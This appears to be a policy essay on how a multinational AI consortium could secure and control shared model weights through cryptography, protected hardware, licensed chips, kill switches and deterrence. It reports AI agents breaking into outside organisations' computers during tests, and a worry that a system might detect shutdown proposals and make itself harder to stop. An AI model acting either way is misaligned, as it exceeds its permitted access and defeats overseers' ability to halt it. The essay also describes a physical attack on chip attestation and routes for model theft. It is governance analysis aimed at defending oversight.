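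*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems for running language models privately. It finds that the largest model run under conventional cryptographic protection had 13 billion weights, a size first reached in 2024 and not exceeded since. For a model with 70 billion weights, it projects that the fastest method would take about 115 seconds per token, compared with tens of milliseconds for ordinary computing. A hundred-word answer would take more than four hours. Each token would also use about 1.4 terabytes of fresh key material, which would take another twenty minutes to deliver over a fast local network. The slower methods would need half an hour to several hours per token, unless the servers handled many users' requests in one batch.

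These are extrapolations, and the systems are hard to compare. Das and colleagues found only one pair, out of 1,891, in which both systems had reported results under matching conditions. But the gap is between a thousand and a hundred thousand times, so even big errors would not change the conclusion.

Small models run much faster. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) took about 1.1 seconds to pass 128 tokens through GPT-2, a model from 2019, a quarter less time than the best comparable system. The method assumes that the two servers follow the protocol and do not collude. It also treats the weights as public by default, because it is meant to hide users' questions from the servers. A consortium mainly wants to hide the weights, and doing so would take longer.

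Collusion is a danger when the servers belong to members of one group. *Beyond Latency* (2026) points out that it is difficult to rule out if one provider hosts all the servers in one place. The members could put the servers in different countries, but messages would then take longer. Ma and colleagues estimate that a small model that needs 3.4 seconds on a local network would need 9.9 seconds over a long-distance one. Better cables would solve only part of the problem, since in *Federated Inference* (2026) this kind of computation made small models 50 to 200 times slower even on a single laptop, with no network.

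Training is further from practical use. *Pencil* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that two colluding servers can break most training schemes of this type. The paper's own system withstands collusion, and it fine-tuned an image classifier with 23 million weights in under eight hours. But it withstands collusion by letting one party, the model's owner, see the weights after every step, which the members of a consortium would want to prevent.

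*From Models to Services* (2026) concludes that cryptographic methods offer the strongest guarantees of any it examined, but that most tests use models no larger than about the size of BERT, a 2018 model with at most a few hundred million weights. A consortium could use these methods now for small tasks, such as adding up the members' confidential incident reports, but not to run a frontier model.

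### Protected hardware

Some processors can encrypt everything in their memory with keys that the machine's operator never has. In a process called attestation, the chip also signs a report on the software it has loaded, and anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's records. The members could agree to release their key shares only to machines whose signed report matched a program they had all approved. That program could block export of the weights, count each member's use, and require fresh approval every day.

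This protection slows models very little. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same models on the same machine with protection on and off. With it on, a model with 229 billion weights ran about 1.5 per cent slower on four chips and 3 per cent slower on eight. Training on eight chips was 10 to 13 per cent slower, because the chips had to encrypt the traffic between them. Badly chosen settings increased the slowdown in running a model to 30 or 40 per cent. These results are broadly in line with earlier benchmarks cited in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), which found a slowdown of less than 7 per cent.

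Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, measured speed but did not test whether the protection holds. They used a single server, whereas frontier training runs use thousands of machines, so training could slow down more in practice.

Members that use protected hardware have to trust its makers. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) explains that Nvidia's H100 chip relies on a trusted Intel or AMD processor beside it. All three companies are American. If the US government ordered one of them to sign a false report, members abroad would find this very hard to detect. Such an order would be a much more drastic step than the Fable 5 letter, but a consortium that wants independence from the United States cannot ignore the possibility.

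Physical access is a more immediate weakness. In October 2025 academic researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, and recovered the secret keys that Intel processors use to sign their reports. With these keys they could forge reports, including some that showed unprotected Nvidia chips as protected. On AMD machines they recovered keys that software was using inside the protected memory, but not the key that signs the reports. The manufacturers do not promise to stop attacks of this kind, because they assume that the owner guards the building. In a consortium, the host guards the building, and the host may be the member the others worry about. Guards and cameras from several countries would help, but the host state could remove them.

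### Chips that need several approvals

Future chips might enforce the members' rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks how the chip is being used. The chip's owner, a quorum of states, or some group in between could set the rules. The second processor could also encrypt weights before they left the device, so that only certain other devices could decrypt them. This would prevent A, if it hosted the data centre, from moving the model to a machine of its own.

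Under what *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls offline licensing, a chip would work only while it had a valid licence, which the members would renew together. An alternative is workload approval, in which the members would have to approve particular jobs. An international authority could change the restrictions later.

Nobody can buy such a chip yet. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the enclosures as conceptual. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that the most important mechanisms will take six to eight years or more. It warns that governments may not have much longer than that, because they can impose such designs only while a few companies make all the advanced chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues instead that the main limit is whether governments and manufacturers will adopt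 the technology.

A consortium would probably find it easier to adopt these chips than a worldwide treaty would, because it needs them only in its own data centres. The members could require them when ordering hardware. But a manufacturer might not redesign its products for one customer, and a consortium that started today would probably train several generations of models before the chips arrived.

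| Method | Protects weights in use | Cost or maturity in 2025–2026 | What members must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold key | No | Very cheap and widely available | Whoever decrypts the weights |
| Multi-party computation | Yes | At least a thousand times slower at 70 billion weights | That too few servers collude |
| Protected hardware | Yes, except against physical attack | About 1–3 per cent for running a model, 10–13 per cent for training on one server | The chipmakers and the building's guards |
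| Chips that need approvals | Yes, if they work as planned | Early research | The designers and makers of the enclosure |

A threshold key combined with protected hardware is probably the best arrangement available for the next few years. It would stop a careless or mildly dishonest operator, but not a host government willing to send engineers into the building.

### Votes, keys and territory in MacAskill's plan

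If the technology allowed it, MacAskill's plan for Forethought would let any six of the nine founders decrypt the stored weights. Six founders could therefore unlock the model without the United States, even though the eight other founders together hold only 15 per cent of the equity. They could then run it in the data centres outside the United States, which would contain half of the project's computing power. They could do this even if the United States, the majority shareholder, had voted against it.

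The United States could win any ordinary vote but could not unlock a stored model without five other founders. Any four of the other founders could stop it from carrying out even a routine decision that required decryption. But if the model was already running in Texas, American officials could seize the machines without needing any keys. Under MacAskill's proposal, the company hired to develop the AI would also handle unencrypted weights every day, although it would have no votes or keys.

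| Act | Who could do it |
|---|---|
| Win an ordinary vote | The United States alone |
| Decrypt the stored weights | Any six founders, with or without the United States |
| Copy the weights from running machines | The contractor, or the state where the machines are |
| Refuse to decrypt the stored weights | Any four founders |

The founders could match control of the keys to voting power by giving some members more shares. Shamir suggested this in 1979, with the example of a company whose president received three shares, each vice-president two and each executive one. In MacAskill's plan, the United States could hold four shares and its eight allies one each, with nine of the twelve needed to decrypt. Decryption would then require the United States and at least five allies. This is close to the rule for major decisions in his main text, which in practice requires the United States and five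 other founders.

But the United States could then lock everyone else out by withholding its four shares. MacAskill might reasonably prefer his own version, because he wants encryption to guard against American defection, and the United States would have less reason to defect if six allies could carry on without it. The founders should still make that choice openly, because an American president who discovered after signing that six allies could decrypt the model might well treat it as a threat.

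Once the model is running, control will depend more on where its machines are than on how the founders divided the keys. The founders could reduce this mismatch by spreading the machines that run the most capable model across several countries, so that no country has enough of them to run it alone. This would slow the model down, because its parts would have to communicate over long distances. It would also give any of those countries a way to stop it.

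### Who may stop the machines

The kill switches in MacAskill's plan would be least reliable if the United States seized the data centres, because American technicians could disconnect the switches on American territory. The switches would work best in the allies' own data centres, where the allies could cut the power. A chip that ran only while it received signed messages from the members would be harder to free from their control, unless someone broke its protection.

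Critch and Krueger consider whether shutting down a shared system should require every overseer to agree or whether any overseer should be able to act alone. They see some advantage in letting each member of a diverse committee start a shutdown, because this limits the risks that any one member can impose on the public. But they warn that a malicious person who gained the power to stop a system on which society depends could use it as a weapon. They would give this power only to very secure and trustworthy institutions, and would let others who suspected abuse revoke it. They also see this danger as a reason not to build systems whose sudden shutdown would cause widespread harm.

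Members can also abuse the right to revoke a switch. Member A could accuse member D of planning blackmail and have D's switch revoked just before doing something that D would want to stop. An independent arbitrator should therefore decide whether to revoke a switch. Until then, D's switch should keep working, perhaps only if one other member agrees to its use.

Requiring two members to act together has a strong advantage in a larger group. Suppose each of nine switches has an independent 2 per cent chance of falling into the wrong hands each year. The chance that at least one does is about 17 per cent, but the chance that two or more do is only 1.3 per cent. If each of the nine members independently has an even chance of recognising a danger, at least two will do so 98 per cent of the time. With four members the figure is only 69 per cent, so a small group has more reason to let one member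 order a short halt. These figures are too favourable to the extent that one hacker could take over several switches or one misleading test could fool everyone.

Critch and Krueger also raise a problem that satellite owners did not face. A member that suspects the system of working against its overseers may hesitate to propose a shutdown, because the system might learn of the proposal and make itself harder to stop. They recommend that the committee be able to meet where the system cannot observe it. That would at least rule out using the system to summarise the minutes.

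### What a mutual veto does to investment

Keys can enforce only the rules that the members have agreed, and the agreement will have gaps. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, 1986) and *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and John Moore, 1990) study who should own an asset when contracts are incomplete. Both papers treat ownership as the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open, including who may use the asset. Their main point is that this right affects what people are willing to invest before any dispute arises.

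Suppose D could spend $6 million preparing its hospital records to improve the model's diagnoses, and the improvement would be worth $10 million. The members cannot contract for this work because they cannot define good preparation precisely enough for a court. If D could use and sell the improved version freely, it would receive the full $10 million and gain a net $4 million.

Now suppose A and D each have a veto over any new version. Once D has spent the money, A can refuse its consent until D agrees to split the $10 million equally. D would then lose $1 million, because it would receive $5 million for work that cost $6 million. D expects this and does not invest, so the two members miss a joint net gain of $4 million. Economists call this the hold-up problem. In the basic model that Hart and Moore studied, it is never best for more than one party to have a veto over the same asset.

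Joint ownership does better in later work that changes the assumptions. An important case is an investment whose value stays in the asset after the investor leaves, such as a member's improvement to the weights. Suppose A and D can each make an improvement that costs $4 million and yields $10 million.

- If A owns the model alone, A invests and gains $6 million. D does not, because A could use D's improvement without paying for it. The total net gain is $6 million.
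- If both own it with a mutual veto, each receives $5 million from its own $4 million investment, so both invest. The total net gain is $12 million.

If an improvement costs $6 million, joint owners invest nothing, while a sole owner would still make its own improvement and gain $4 million. A mutual veto is therefore better when several members can add something valuable and each contribution costs little compared with what it yields.

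Maija Halonen's *Reputation and the Allocation of Ownership* (2002) found that joint ownership can also work well between partners that deal with each other repeatedly. A quarrel is very damaging when each can block the other, so both have a stronger reason to keep an informal promise to share fairly. Hongbin Cai's *A Theory of Joint Asset Ownership* (2003) showed that joint ownership can help when partners would otherwise spend their effort preparing to work without each other. Stephanie Rosenkranz and Patrick Schmitz's *Optimal Allocation of Ownership Rights in Dynamic R&D Alliances* (2003) found that joint ownership can make partners more willing to disclose know-how, since neither can exploit the results without the other.

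An AI consortium meets several of these conditions. Its members put much of their investment into the weights and expect to train one model after another. But repeated dealings restrain a member only while it cares about the partnership's future. A government that expected the next model to give it a decisive lead might think it no longer needed partners.

This theory also assumes that a veto stops the other members from using the asset. A member with a secret copy of the weights can ignore the veto, so the economic case for joint ownership depends on good custody.

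The members could solve part of the hold-up problem by sharing costs that an accountant can check. If A paid half of D's $6 million in advance, each would spend $3 million and receive $5 million. This works for computing time and data licences, but less well for the attention of good engineers, because D could bill the consortium for its best engineers and send weaker ones.

### Knowledge, answers and the system's own actions

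A secrecy clause cannot stop engineers from remembering which experiments failed, and a competitor that hires them can avoid repeating those failures. The consortium could divide the work so few people understood all of it, but divided teams find mistakes more slowly. Many members will also have joined partly so their own engineers could learn, and they would object to rules that prevented this.

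A model's answers can also help people train an imitation of it, a process called distillation. Bluemke and colleagues distinguish between keeping the inputs of a computation private, which encryption and protected hardware do, and limiting what people can infer from its outputs. Techniques such as differential privacy, which adds carefully measured noise to results, can limit what people infer about individual records in the data. They are much less useful against distillation, because distillation aims to copy the model's general abilities, and customers are paying for answers that display those abilities.

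If the data centre limits its outgoing traffic to 100 kilobytes a second, a thief would need almost four months to send out one terabyte of weights. But Feng and colleagues distilled models for their pool using answers to only about 12,000 questions. At four kilobytes per answer, that is 48 megabytes, which would take eight minutes to send. The resulting model would be much weaker, and a serious attempt to imitate a frontier system would need far more answers. The consortium could limit each user's requests and look for suspicious patterns. But a member that runs a national health service has good reasons to send millions of requests, and distillation would be easy to hide among them.

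Finally, the system may do things that no member has approved. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside organisations' computers during tests. Keys control who may start a model, but not what an agent does with an internet connection and passwords once it is running. All four members could approve a task without expecting the agent to attack a supplier to complete it.

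Some of the methods that protect the weights would make such behaviour harder to notice. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that private computation may complicate monitoring that relies on seeing users' requests. They suggest controlling who has access, limiting the number of requests, and checking answers when the system reveals them. Protected hardware makes monitoring easier because the approved program can include a monitor that reads everything and reports only what breaks the rules.

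Somebody also has to respond to the monitor's reports. Critch and Krueger warn that involving more groups can spread responsibility so widely that nobody acts on a problem everyone knows about. A consortium of four governments should name an officer for each shift who may pause the agents without calling a meeting.

### Whether visible breaches are enough

The members may not need complete control if they can detect breaches and penalize those responsible. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) aim to detect a state's diversion of nuclear material early enough for other governments to respond. They expect the risk of detection to deter most attempts, although they do not make diversion physically impossible.

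Imperfect technology is much more useful for this purpose. If A opens the protected machines or replaces the approved program, it has to forge the signed reports perfectly, or the other members will know within hours that something is wrong. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that governments find existing stockpiles of AI chips and require new chips to prove their location in order to work, which would help reveal a secret data centre. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) expects intelligence agencies to search for violations as well, so the members would not have to rely on the chips alone.

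A rational member will keep to the rules if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from the breach.

If member A could make $100 million by selling an unauthorised licence and had an even chance of being caught, a penalty of more than $200 million would deter it. A consortium can impose that penalty by holding back part of A's income. It can do the same to a member that exceeds its computing allowance or distils the model for its own companies.

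Deterrence works best against breaches that take a long time. To train a successor in secret, A would need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity for months, which would give the others time to stop the run or withdraw their support. Copying a finished model is much faster. A state that diverts nuclear material still has to build a weapon, which gives inspectors some warning, but a state that copies a model can use it the same day if it has the chips. Even if the others detected the theft at once, they would be too late to prevent it. They could punish the state or take copies themselves. Taking copies would restore the balance between the members but leave more copies for outsiders to steal.

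The penalty also has to hurt the member that breaks the rules. A could punish D by closing its account, but D might have no way to punish A, which hosts the machines. The agreement could partly correct this imbalance by keeping some of A's income in a bank account abroad, which the others could claim once an arbitrator had confirmed a breach. This would seriously deter a government that saw the model as a source of revenue, but hardly deter one that expected to win a war with it.
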